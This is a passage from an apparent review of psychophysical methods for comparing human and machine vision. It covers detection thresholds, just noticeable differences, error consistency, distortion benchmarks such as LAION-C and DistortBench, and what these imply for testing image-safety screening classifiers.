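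A two-alternative forced-choice (2AFC) version would be even cleaner. The model would see a patterned image and a plain one of the same average brightness, and choose the one with the pattern. The tester would present each pair in both orders and fit a curve that rises from 50% correct, with the threshold at 75%. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* uses a design that could serve as a template, with 400 image pairs per condition and a Weibull fit to left-or-right choices. Twenty contrasts with 40 pairs each, shown in both orders, would take 1,600 queries per wording and frequency, the same number as in the original study. If the thresholds still varied with wording, a shifting tendency to say "yes" could not explain it.

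### The smallest difference a model reports

A tester can ask a model whether two pictures differ instead of whether a pattern is present. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) defines the just noticeable difference as the smallest change to an input that a model perceives. The study tested 20 general models on 12 kinds of change, most at 50 levels. Its dataset has about 21,600 original pictures and 489,000 altered ones.

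The search starts with the original picture and its mildest alteration. The model answers "yes" or "no" to whether it detects a difference and explains its answer. After a "no", the search moves up to the next level of alteration. A "yes" is valid only if a second language model classifies the explanation as consistent with it. The threshold is the first of three consecutive levels at which the model gives a valid "yes".

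The altered picture at the threshold then becomes the new reference, and the search continues from there to the next noticeable change. If the first threshold is level 15 and the model next detects a change at level 29, the thresholds form a staircase with steps at 15 and 29. ("Staircase" here describes the results, not the staircase procedures described earlier.) For brightness, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a second threshold on 489 pictures and a third on 127.

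The next table gives the average first threshold for five of the models and for 12 people. Levels are comparable only within a column, and JPEG has 100 levels instead of 50.

| Observer | Blur | Brightness | Contrast | JPEG | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.24 | 8.91 | 3.42 | 52.68 | 2.24 |
| GPT-4o | 1.25 | 20.26 | 14.96 | 41.28 | 7.76 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.27 | 19.66 | 15.57 | 44.38 | 8.69 |
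| InternVL2.5-78B | 1.77 | 21.84 | 20.43 | 46.43 | 17.48 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 2.86 | 33.35 | 34.68 | 85.75 | 7.88 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 47.69 | 48.31 | 47.07 | 99.64 | 49.13 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models fall well short of people. That holds for brightness, contrast and noise, but the best models reported JPEG damage at lower levels than people did. The blur results don't distinguish among the best observers, because blur level 1 already has a radius of one pixel and nearly every observer that could see the blur responded at that level.

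The search never presents two identical pictures, so it can't measure false alarms. A program that always answered "yes" with a plausible explanation would score 1 in every column and beat the human observers. A program that ignored the pictures and answered "yes" at random to half of the pairs would start its first run of three "yes" answers at level 12 on average, which is lower than the best model's threshold for contrast (14.96) or brightness (19.66). The random program would also produce a series of later thresholds, so a stair-like pattern alone isn't evidence of human-like perception.

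The models' thresholds differed greatly between kinds of damage, which would not happen if they answered at random or merely had a constant tendency to say "yes". But a preliminary experiment suggests that a bias toward "yes" affected at least one model. On pictures where people needed a contrast change of about level 5.8 to notice anything, Qwen2.5-VL-3B reported a difference in 75% of pairs at or below level 5.

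In the main experiment, the same model had a high contrast threshold of 36.39. The contradiction may arise because the preliminary experiment left out invalid replies (those that were contradictory, garbled or incomplete), while the main search counted them as failures to notice. For several models, including LLaVA-OneVision-7B, more than 80% of replies were invalid, mostly because they were incomplete. A threshold near 50 may therefore mean that a model did not write a usable explanation.

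Comparing the two LLaVA-OneVision models supports this reading. Both use the same type of image encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers, but one has a much larger language model. Their blur thresholds are 2.86 and 47.69. This gap is more likely to come from the language model than from the encoder.

The wording of the question also affected the result. When Chen and colleagues named the kind of damage instead of asking about differences in general, the blur thresholds of four models fell by 38% on average. Naming the damage might direct a model's attention to it or just encourage a "yes". Adding identical pairs, which are easy to make, would help distinguish these explanations. Reporting the share of invalid replies next to each threshold would show when the threshold reflects a model's ability to write a valid reply more than its vision.

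### Thresholds from internal features

Researchers can measure a model's response from its internal features instead of asking it questions. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 45 vision models, which its table of results lists as 43 image encoders, a direct comparison of pixels and an existing model of human vision. Some of the encoders, such as OpenCLIP's, are of a type that multimodal models use to process pictures.

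The encoder receives a faint pattern and a plain image, and returns a list of numbers, called features, for each. The measure of difference is the angle between the two lists:

S = (1/π) × arccos[(F₁ · F₂) / (|F₁| |F₂|)]

where F₁ and F₂ are the features. S is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

To get a threshold from the angle, the tester has to decide how large an angle counts as noticing a difference, because without random noise any angle above zero is enough to tell the two images apart. This cut-off is the tester's criterion. Cai and colleagues avoided choosing one by checking the angles against known human thresholds. At each of 20 spatial frequencies, they set the contrast to between 0.5 and 2 times the human threshold. If an encoder matches human vision, S should depend only on this multiple and not on the frequency, and the rank correlation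 between S and the multiple is then 1.

For simple grey patterns, the correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.59. Only 9 of the 43 encoders did better than a direct comparison of the pixels, which gave 0.47. Agreement was much closer for masking, where a pattern is harder to see on top of another. The best DINOv2 encoders reached 0.95 and 0.98 in the two masking tests, against 0.51 and 0.67 for pixels. *JLD* (2026), which builds a measure of visual difference from a frozen encoder, found similarly mixed results. Its measure reproduced masking but was most sensitive at a lower spatial frequency than people are.

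Bypassing words prevents the result from depending on the phrasing of a question, a preference for "yes" or an incomplete explanation. It also lets the tester present much fainter patterns. Ordinary image files have 256 levels per colour, and near mid-grey one step changes the brightness of a typical screen by about 1.7%. Cai and colleagues point out that rounding to these levels often creates errors larger than human thresholds, so they changed the encoders to accept unrounded values. If the contrast sensitivity study used ordinary images, rounding would have badly distorted its faintest patterns before they reached the model, making its comparison with human sensitivity unreliable at low contrast.

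The main drawback of an encoder test is that a difference in the features may never affect the model's answer. The language model may not use the difference, or may never have learned to connect it with a word such as "blurred". The test also requires access to the model's internals, which commercial models such as GPT-4o don't offer. The scores also depend on how the distance between features is measured. Cai and colleagues tried several measures and kept the angle because it agreed best with the human data, so their scores somewhat favour the encoders.

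PsyPhy showed how to obtain a threshold from features without choosing a cut-off. In its two-choice task, the software compared the features of a damaged picture with those of the original and of a different object, and the choice counted as correct if the original matched better. Under blur, accuracy fell below 80% (guessing would give 50%). The same approach would work for a multimodal model's encoder. Running the verbal 2AFC test on the same pictures would show where information is lost. If the damaged picture's features match the original better but the model names the wrong picture, the loss occurs after the encoder.

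### Do these thresholds predict screening errors?

None of these experiments tested a screening classifier or scored a safe/unsafe label, so they offer no direct evidence that a low threshold means fewer misses or false alarms. Chen and colleagues came closest by testing whether damage that a model does not report affects its other work. They compressed the images in MME, a benchmark with 14 types of question, to about the level of each model's JPEG threshold and counted how many answers changed.

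| Model | JPEG quality used (out of 100) | Answers changed, average over 14 types, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 55 | 11.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 16 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3 | 13.7 |

The threshold marked a safe amount of compression for GPT-4o and Gemini, but not for InternVL2.5-78B, which changed a quarter of its answers about the position of objects. LLaVA-OneVision-72B was much slower to report compression, yet its answers were more stable than InternVL's under far heavier compression. Reporting damage quickly and working despite it are evidently different abilities. The count of changed answers doesn't show how many became wrong, which an operator would need to know.

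A threshold measured for one kind of damage may also not hold when several kinds occur together, as they often do in real photographs. Chen and colleagues changed brightness and contrast each by a fifth of a Gemini model's threshold, and the model detected the combined change in 57% of pictures. When they combined brightness and colour instead, it detected the change in only 2%.

The internal measurements are also weak predictors. Across DINO, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP encoders, Cai and colleagues found correlations of 0.55 to 0.8 in magnitude between classification performance and how well an encoder matched people on masking and on judging clearly visible contrasts, with a weaker correlation for faint patterns. Screening seldom depends on detecting a barely visible pattern on a plain background. Finding the edge of a roof in a blurred photograph is more like a masking task, because the surrounding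 detail makes the edge harder to detect.

For now, these thresholds are most useful for deciding what to test. If a model's sensitivity peaks in one frequency band, the test set should include extra safe and unsafe examples with damage to that band. To find out whether the thresholds predict screening errors, a researcher would have to measure them for a group of classifiers, then record each classifier's misses and false alarms under the same damage. With eight classifiers, the rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

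## Experiments that give people and machines the same stimuli

Testing people on the same pictures helps to explain why a machine fails. The picture may no longer show the edge of a roof if people can't see it through the blur either, but if they still see it easily, the fault lies with the classifier. Most of the experiments below asked observers to name the object in a picture. Many of the machines were image classifiers that take no text or sound, and none was a dedicated screening classifier.

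### People against the networks of the 2010s

*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) tested people and three image-recognition networks on the same kinds of damaged photograph. Each person saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of noise for another 200, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories such as dog, car or chair. The noise limits the brain's feedback processing, a kind of processing the networks lack. The task is forced choice in the broad sense, with one stimulus and 16 permitted answers, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The experiments had three to five participants each and 39,680 trials in total.

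The networks did better than people on undamaged colour photographs, but people did better when random noise was added. The width of the noise, w, is the most it can change a pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Raising w from 0 to 0.1 lowered people's accuracy from 80.5% to 75.1%, and that of VGG-16, the best of the three networks, from 89.9% to 44.0%.

Geirhos and colleagues also measured thresholds. They estimated the level of damage at which each observer scored 50%, by drawing a straight line between the two nearest points. For a comparison of errors, they then looked for noise widths at which people and networks had nearly the same accuracy:

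| Observer | Width at about 46% correct | Width at about 17% correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| AlexNet | 0.06 | 0.10 |

People withstood noise roughly three to six times as wide.

Some of the networks' loss of accuracy may have come from response bias. At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of the pictures and GoogLeNet for 86%, although only one picture in 16 showed a bottle. VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%. People spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories. As with position lock, the low accuracy doesn't show how much evidence was left. Subtracting each category's average score at that noise level would remove a constant bias towards "bottle" and give a better estimate.

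A year later, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, by Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, extended the comparison to twelve kinds of image change and 82,880 human trials. It reported accuracy at fixed levels of change instead of thresholds. People and networks were about equally accurate on mild colour changes. People did better on everything else, slightly at low contrast and by a larger margin with blur, rotation and uniform noise (the kind used in 2017).

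They then trained new networks on damaged pictures. A network trained on one kind of damage consistently beat people on that kind, so these networks could learn to cope with noise. But this training rarely helped with other kinds of damage. Two networks were each trained on eight kinds of picture, one without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Each scored between 11% and 14% on the noise left out of its training, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. People scored about 46% on the same uniform noise without any comparable training.

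The two types of noise look very similar to people, so Becker and colleagues' warning about defocus and motion blur also applies to noise.

### The reversal in LAION-C

Blur, noise and compression are common in pictures on the web, and many newer models learned from billions of such pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that a good score on older benchmarks such as ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model has met the damage before. They designed six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur in any training set:

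- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and displaces its colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares of a grid much brighter or darker.

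Li and colleagues gave the same task to 19 people, 58 vision models and two general multimodal models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each person judged 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials. They looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 categories. Li and colleagues measured accuracy at five fixed levels of each distortion. The table gives the percentage correct, averaged over the five levels.

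| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 |

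Each person saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" score in the last row is the average of the highest human scores on each distortion. A single image classifier, EVA-G, beat that average by 12 points.

Its lead comes from the three distortions that cover the object or change its lighting. On the other three, people and the best models were close. The half-point difference on glitched pictures is a tie, because each person's score there is based on 300 trials and has a standard error of more than 2 points. At the strongest level of vertical lines, the best person still beat every model.

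The stickers hid about 66% of the object at the mildest level and 92% at the strongest. Li and colleagues suspect that the models used whatever background remained visible, so their success with covered objects may not come from seeing the objects. Background is a legitimate clue in a naming task, since boats tend to be on water, but relying on it is more dangerous in screening. A classifier that recognised the rooftop photograph by its skyline might also flag a trampoline in a garden with a view of the city.

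The older claim that people are more robust than machines was correct for the networks of its time, but it no longer holds for object recognition in general. On LAION-C, a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%, less than half the average person's score, so the reversal comes from newer models and not from a change in the task. People also had more than ten times as long to look as in the earlier experiments, which should have helped them. Whether people or machines do better now depends on the model and the type of damage. The two multimodal models, both from 2024, beat the average person overall, with 54.1% and 50.2%, but did worse on mosaic and glitched pictures.

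Neither people nor the models came close to using all the information in the distorted pictures. Li and colleagues trained one of the vision models on the six distortions, using other photographs, and its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. People's failure to recognize a damaged picture is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the picture has lost its information.

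### Equal accuracy, different errors

Two observers with the same accuracy may fail on the same pictures or on entirely different ones. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), measures how far their successes and failures coincide beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, depends only on their accuracies p_A and p_B:

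p_e = p_A × p_B + (1 − p_A) × (1 − p_B)

A κ of 1 means that the observers fail on exactly the same pictures, and a κ of 0 means that their failures overlap no more than those of two independent observers would.

Suppose a person and three models judge the same 100 blurred pictures, and each gets 80 right. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for every pair.

| | Both right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
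|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and model E | 72 | 12 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Person and model F | 64 | 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Person and model G | 60 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

The three models have the same accuracy, but if the person reviews the same 100 blurred pictures after the model, the pair will miss 12 with model E and none with model G. Human-like errors make a model easier to predict but make a human reviewer less useful as a second check.

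Real networks show the same contrast. Geirhos and colleagues compared people and networks at matched accuracy. On nearly clean pictures, the two confused similar categories. With more noise, their errors diverged sharply even though their accuracy was still equal, largely because the networks kept giving the same few answers.

κ has two weaknesses that matter for tests with damaged inputs. It can be high without any shared difficulty on individual pictures. Suppose a person and a model are each right on 90% of lightly blurred pictures and 10% of heavily blurred ones, and their errors are independent within each level. They agree on 82% of pictures at either level, exactly as chance predicts, so κ is 0 at both. If the tester pools equal numbers from the two levels, both observers have an overall accuracy of 50% and the expected agreement falls to 50%. The observed agreement is still 82%, so

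κ = (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64

which reflects only the fact that both find heavy blur harder.

κ also has a ceiling when the two accuracies differ. If a person gets 80% right and a model 95%, they can both be right on at most 80% of pictures and both wrong on at most 5%. The highest possible agreement is 0.85 and the chance level is 0.77, so κ can't exceed 0.35. A model that is much better than people will look unlike them even if it fails only on pictures that people also get wrong.

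On LAION-C, no model's κ with people exceeded about 0.45. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. That is plausible, but the accuracy ceiling alone would lower κ for the strongest models. Their calculation also seems to combine all levels of damage, which raises κ.

### Ordering damage by its difficulty for people

Calculating κ separately at each level removes the pooling problem but doesn't settle which levels to compare across different kinds of damage. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) uses human performance to choose them. The study measured agreement of errors, not thresholds, and reused data from an object-naming task with the same 16-category format, in which four people had judged each combination of distortion and level.

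They first convert each accuracy a to its log-odds, ln[a/(1 − a)], because accuracies on clean pictures bunch together near 100%. The difficulty score is then

Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u

where l_d is the average log-odds on the damaged pictures, l_u the average on undamaged ones, and s_u the standard deviation among the undamaged results. On undamaged pictures the average was 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, and the standard deviation was 0.28. If all four people score 80% on some kind of damage, the log-odds are 1.39 and Δ is −2.7. If they score 50%, the log-odds are 0 and Δ is −7.6.

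Human accuracy puts very different kinds of damage on one scale. A filter that leaves only fine edges and a blur that removes them produce very different pictures, yet at certain settings they lower human accuracy by about the same amount. Statistical clustering of the scores gave four groups: nearly undamaged, moderate, severe and extreme. People performed at chance in the extreme group. Xu and colleagues sensibly leave that group out of the comparison with models, because errors made by guessing have no pattern that models could share.

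The study compared people with 31 models of three types, at the same damage levels. Convolutional networks analyse a picture with small filters that slide across it. Vision transformers divide the picture into patches and relate every patch to the others. The vision-language models were CLIP and BLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions. Both are multimodal, but most of the conflict experiments tested conversational models instead.

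On moderately damaged images, vision-language models and convolutional networks made errors more like people's than vision transformers did. On severely damaged images, convolutional networks' errors were less like people's than those of both other types, and their agreement with people (κ) was close to zero for strong blur and strong noise. Only vision-language models were near the top at both levels of damage, but no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another.

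The ranking combines κ with a second measure, misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers give the same wrong answer on the pictures they both get wrong, again corrected for chance. The two measures can give different results. When contrast was very low, people agreed closely on which pictures were too hard but seldom gave the same wrong name. Some other distortions led several people to see the same wrong object. Shared errors of this kind would be more worrying in a safety classifier, because a reviewer may make the same mistake as the classifier, whether that is a false alarm or a missed danger.

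Vision transformers may have ranked low under moderate damage partly because they were often more accurate than the other models. The ceiling on κ is lower for a model that makes far fewer errors than people. Xu and colleagues divide each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people, but this doesn't correct the problem, since two people usually have similar accuracies. Vision-language models learned from much larger collections of pictures than most of the other models, so their closeness to people may come from the amount or variety of data instead of the captions.

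The scale is useful to testers whether or not they accept the rankings. Comparing classifiers at levels of blur, noise and compression that reduce human accuracy by the same amount is fairer than using "severity 3" of each. This requires human data for the specific pictures and task, because damage that barely affects people's ability to name a dog may hide the edge of a roof.

### Naming the damage

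*DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tests whether a general multimodal model can identify the damage to a picture, whereas all the previous tests required identifying the object despite the damage. The model sees one damaged picture, without the original, and must identify the distortion and its severity. A typical answer is "Gaussian blur, level 3". The benchmark has 13,500 four-option questions covering 27 distortions at five levels, and it measures accuracy at those fixed levels.

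The best of 18 models, Qwen3.5 27B, scored 61.9%, and GPT-5.4 scored 51.6%. Three people with experience in imaging answered 256 of the questions. Individually they averaged 60.2%, and their majority vote scored 65.7% (95% confidence interval 59.4% to 71.5%).

Goyal and colleagues present the majority vote as a human lead, though they warn that it is only indicative. The lead is even weaker than they suggest, because the 65.7% leaves out 23 pictures on which the three people had no majority. If those count as wrong, the figure drops to 59.8%, slightly below the best model. The models also answered the full set of questions, while the people saw only a small sample. On this evidence, the best model and a trained person are about equal.

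The answer options contain a clue that weakens the test further. One wrong option has the right distortion with the wrong level, another has the wrong distortion with the right level, and the third is wrong on both. The right distortion and the right level therefore each appear at least twice. If the wrong values are otherwise random, an observer who picks the option whose distortion and level both appear more than once will be right more than four times in five without looking at the picture. The scores suggest that no model fully exploits this clue. Running the models without pictures, as Saxena and colleagues did for their own benchmark, would show whether any of them benefit from it.

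People chose the right type of distortion 83.6% of the time and the right level 69.9% of the time, so judging severity was harder. Guessing would score 50% on each, because two of the four options have the right type and two have the right level.

Recognising an object through noise and naming the noise are different abilities because each requires the observer to disregard information the other needs. A model trained to give the same label to clean and noisy images of dogs may even learn to discard the information it would need to tell the clean images from the noisy ones.

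The effect of severity also differs. Stronger damage makes an object harder to recognise, but it usually makes the damage itself easier to identify. GPT-5.4 rose from 38.4% at the mildest level to 72.9% at the strongest. For the other observers the rise was less regular:

| Percentage correct at severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 61.9 | 53.8 | 66.7 | 63.8 | 77.2 |
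| Qwen3.5 27B | 64.7 | 55.7 | 54.4 | 61.8 | 73.0 |

The human figures are based on fewer than 50 pictures per level on average, so the dip at level 2 could be due to chance, although the model's figures also dip there.

People and models also had trouble with different distortions. People recognised the smeared look of excessive noise removal 83% of the time, while the models averaged 26%, about the same as guessing. A model that could name damage reliably would be useful in screening, because it could trigger a request for a better copy or send the post to a reviewer.

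### Where a duck becomes a rabbit

A picture can also be unclear because it supports two interpretations equally. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* measured the point at which observers switch from one interpretation to the other, which makes it the closest of the recent comparisons to a threshold experiment.

An image generator made the pictures from a blend of two text prompts, "a duck" and "a rabbit". The mixing ratio α was 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, where 0 means all duck and 1 means all rabbit. The researchers also used six settings of the guidance scale, which controls how closely the generator follows the text. They generated ten pictures for each combination, 300 in all. Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit".

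For each person and guidance setting, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of "rabbit" answers. The value of α at which the curve crosses 50% is the boundary. The bias is that value minus 0.5, so a negative bias means that the observer needs less than an even blend to answer "rabbit". The machines were eight image classifiers trained on ImageNet, none of them multimodal. These are the results for people and three of the classifiers at a guidance scale of 7.5:

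| Observer | Boundary (α) | Bias | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.480 | −0.020 | 6.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.455 | −0.045 | 8.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.419 | −0.081 | 7.9 |
| CORnet-S | 0.399 | −0.101 | 7.2 |

A slope of 6.4 means that near the boundary, raising α by 0.01 adds about 6.4 percentage points to the share of "rabbit" answers. All eight classifiers were more biased towards "rabbit" than people were at every guidance setting, and most had steeper curves. CORnet-S, whose design imitates the brain's visual system, was no more human-like than the others.

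The difference in bias may come from ImageNet's labels much more than from perception. Only two labels count as ducks here, "drake" and "red-breasted merganser", while three count as rabbits or hares. The researchers average the probabilities within each animal, which corrects for the number of labels but not for how well they fit. If a generated duck resembles neither kind, the classifier assigns its probability to unrelated labels instead, and the comparison between the two animals favours "rabbit". The classifiers' biases were smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment with elephants and rabbits, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

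The difference in slope is less certain still. A classifier gives the same output every time, so the researchers created 19 simulated participants for each one by drawing answers at random according to its output probabilities. If a classifier gave "rabbit" a probability of 0.7, each simulated participant had a 70% chance of answering "rabbit". Always choosing the more likely animal would usually produce a steeper curve from the same classifier, so the machine slope depends on the method of choosing answers as well as the model. Many of the published slopes also lie outside their confidence intervals, including the human value of 6.4, whose interval runs from 4.4 to 5.9.

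Neither "duck" nor "rabbit" is a wrong answer for an even blend of the two, so the boundary between them depends on the criterion used. A screening classifier whose boundary was similarly shifted from people's would flag borderline posts that people consider acceptable, or pass ones they consider unacceptable, even when the pictures are sharp.

### Conflicting speech and safety labels

All these comparisons used pictures without any text or sound that could contradict them. The McGurk effect arises from such a conflict in speech. A person who hears "ba" while watching a speaker say "ga" often reports "da", which matches neither input. AV-HuBERT, a model that learns from speech and lip movements together, can process the same clips.

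The Vision Ratio would discard each "da", although that answer may be the best evidence that the observer combined the two inputs.

Averages can also hide a difference in variability. Suppose five of ten listeners report "da" on every trial and the other five never do, while each of ten runs of a model outputs it on half the trials. The average is 50% for both groups, yet no listener behaves like the model. Comparing the spread between listeners with the spread between runs would reveal this, provided the runs differ in a way that could plausibly stand in for differences between people, such as in how the model was trained.

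None of these experiments had people and a classifier judge whether the same damaged post was safe. The portrait test by Kim and colleagues was closer to screening than object naming is, but it involved judging whether a face was AI-generated, not whether a post was harmful. Object-naming results are a poor substitute because a safety label also depends on a policy and often on a caption. A person may recognise the figure and the roof in a blurred photograph and still be unsure whether the caption "I want to fly" makes the post unsafe.

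The missing experiment could use existing methods. People and classifiers would receive the same written policy and the same posts, such as the rooftop and trampoline photographs with their shared caption, at several levels of blur. Both could answer "safe", "unsafe" or "can't tell". Counting the answers separately for safe and unsafe posts at each level would show whether people lose sensitivity at the same rate as the classifier. It would also show whether people answer "safe" more often as the blur increases, or answer "unsafe" more often, much as LLaVA answered "private" more often under salt noise.

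## When a human and a machine threshold can be compared

A classifier may tolerate more blur than people judging the same posts, even if both see equally well. The people may have seen each picture for only a fifth of a second, for example, or the classifier's software may have resized the picture first. A tester therefore has to decide which conditions to equalise, based on the purpose of the comparison.

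### Competence and performance

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", so the slip is a failure of performance. Someone who can't understand a Mandarin sentence because they never learned Mandarin lacks competence.

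Psychologists use this distinction to compare minds that can't take the same test. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, so they may drop toys because their hands are clumsy. A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead, and he still failed to learn its grammar.

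Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. One is to give the machine a human limitation. Tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make a network answer "dog" while people notice nothing. Part of this difference comes from the eye, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that people and networks process pictures very differently. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that still fooled them. The successful changes gave the cat doglike features, and people who saw the pictures briefly also called them dogs.

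Such a limitation has to be applied to the picture, because describing it to the model doesn't work. Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, gave 14 general multimodal models clean photographs and told the models they had poor eyesight, with an acuity that matched one of several levels of blur. At the worst acuity, people who saw the matching blurred photographs performed at chance, but the models still named 84% to 98% of the objects. Blurring the photographs lowered the accuracy of all 14 models.

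Firestone also suggests testing people under a machine's limitations. A network may label some patterns of noise "crossword puzzle" with high confidence. A person would describe the same pattern as bars and swirls, but the network can only output labels from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from labels on that list, people's choices matched the network's more often than chance would predict.

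When neither approach works, the tester can adapt the task to each observer, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and children with stickers. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) did this with general multimodal models. In the pictures for people, a speech bubble marked the speaker and a line showed where someone was looking. The models struggled with these pictures, so the researchers described both cues in text and drew a green box around the object in question. Such changes are reasonable in a study of word use, but in a robustness test they could remove the weakness that the tester wants to measure.

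### Closed contours, same-different tasks and the recognition gap

*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) shows that conclusions can change with how a network is trained or how the test is designed. Its three case studies use image-recognition networks, which take no text or sound, and they measure accuracy instead of thresholds.

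In the first, the task was to tell whether a line drawing contained a closed outline. People are thought to do this by following the whole line, while networks rely mainly on local detail, so Funke and colleagues expected networks to do poorly. Yet a ResNet-50 trained on such drawings scored 99.95%. A reader could easily conclude from this score that the network had learned what a closed outline is.

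They then changed the drawings without retraining the network. It still worked on curved outlines and on outlines with more segments, but its accuracy fell to about chance when the lines had a different colour or thickness. People scored 91% when the lines were white instead of black, slightly more than their original 88%. Funke and colleagues also trained BagNet-33, which combines evidence from patches of 33 by 33 pixels and can't follow a whole outline. It scored close to 90%, because many of the open outlines could be identified by a loose end on a short line. ResNet-50 apparently didn't depend much on this clue, since it did well on a set of drawings where BagNet failed. The results still show that the task doesn't require following the whole outline, but how ResNet-50 solves it is unknown.

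The human and machine scores also come from different tasks, since people chose between two drawings while the network classified one at a time. For an unbiased observer, a score of 88% on pairs corresponds to about 80% on single drawings, so the network's lead was larger than the difference between the raw scores.

The second case is judging whether two shapes are the same. Kim, Ricci and Serre found that networks easily learned spatial relations, such as one shape being inside another, but struggled with "same" and "different". On one problem that people learn from six examples, their best network was no better than chance after a million examples. They concluded that feedback processes such as attention and working memory are probably important for this kind of reasoning. Firestone considers this a real difference in competence, like Nim's failure to learn grammar.

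Funke and colleagues showed that feedback is not necessary. The earlier networks had at most six layers, so the team tried a ResNet-50 already trained to recognise photographs. With 28,000 training images, it reached high accuracy on all 23 problems without any feedback. But with only 1,000 images, it still did worse on same-different problems than on spatial ones. Firestone's narrower point, that people learn the relation from far fewer examples, also still holds. The reason for this difference is unclear, though, because an adult who sees six examples already has a lifetime of visual experience.

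The third case is the recognition gap. Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs or lowered their resolution until most people could no longer recognise the object. The gap is the fall in recognition rate between the smallest recognisable version and the next reduction. It averaged 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machines on the same images, and they concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the machines lacked.

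Those crops, however, came from a search based on human answers. When Funke and colleagues ran a similar search using BagNet-33's outputs, its gap was 0.99. People and the network can therefore both fail abruptly, but they need different details. The larger gap doesn't show that the network fails more abruptly than a person, because the human figure averages over people who may each fail suddenly at a different crop, while 0.99 is the fall in one network's confidence.

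A set of posts blurred until people can only just judge them would have the same flaw as the human-selected crops. It would test people at their threshold but the classifier at an arbitrary point on its curve.

### Units, viewing distance and resizing

A claim about "twice the noise" is ambiguous unless the tester names the unit. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise from 20 to 40 brightness levels quadruples the noise power, which is the square of the standard deviation. Pixel values are also not proportional to light. On a standard screen, a value of 128 out of 255 gives about 22% of the maximum light, so the same change in pixel value changes the light by different amounts in dark and bright areas. Cai and colleagues therefore defined their patterns in units of light and converted them to pixel values with a model of a screen.

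Viewing distance is harder to match because a model has none. Human sensitivity to fine patterns depends on cycles per degree of the visual field, and a degree covers more of the screen when the viewer sits further away. For a model, the researcher has to assume a number of pixels per degree:

cycles per degree = pixels per degree / pixels per cycle

*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* assumed 64 pixels per degree. Cai and colleagues assumed 60, which is typical of a modern monitor, but they call the choice arbitrary. If a model is most sensitive to a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels, its sensitivity peaks at 4 cycles per degree under the first assumption, 3.75 under the second, and 2 if the researcher assumes 32 pixels per degree.

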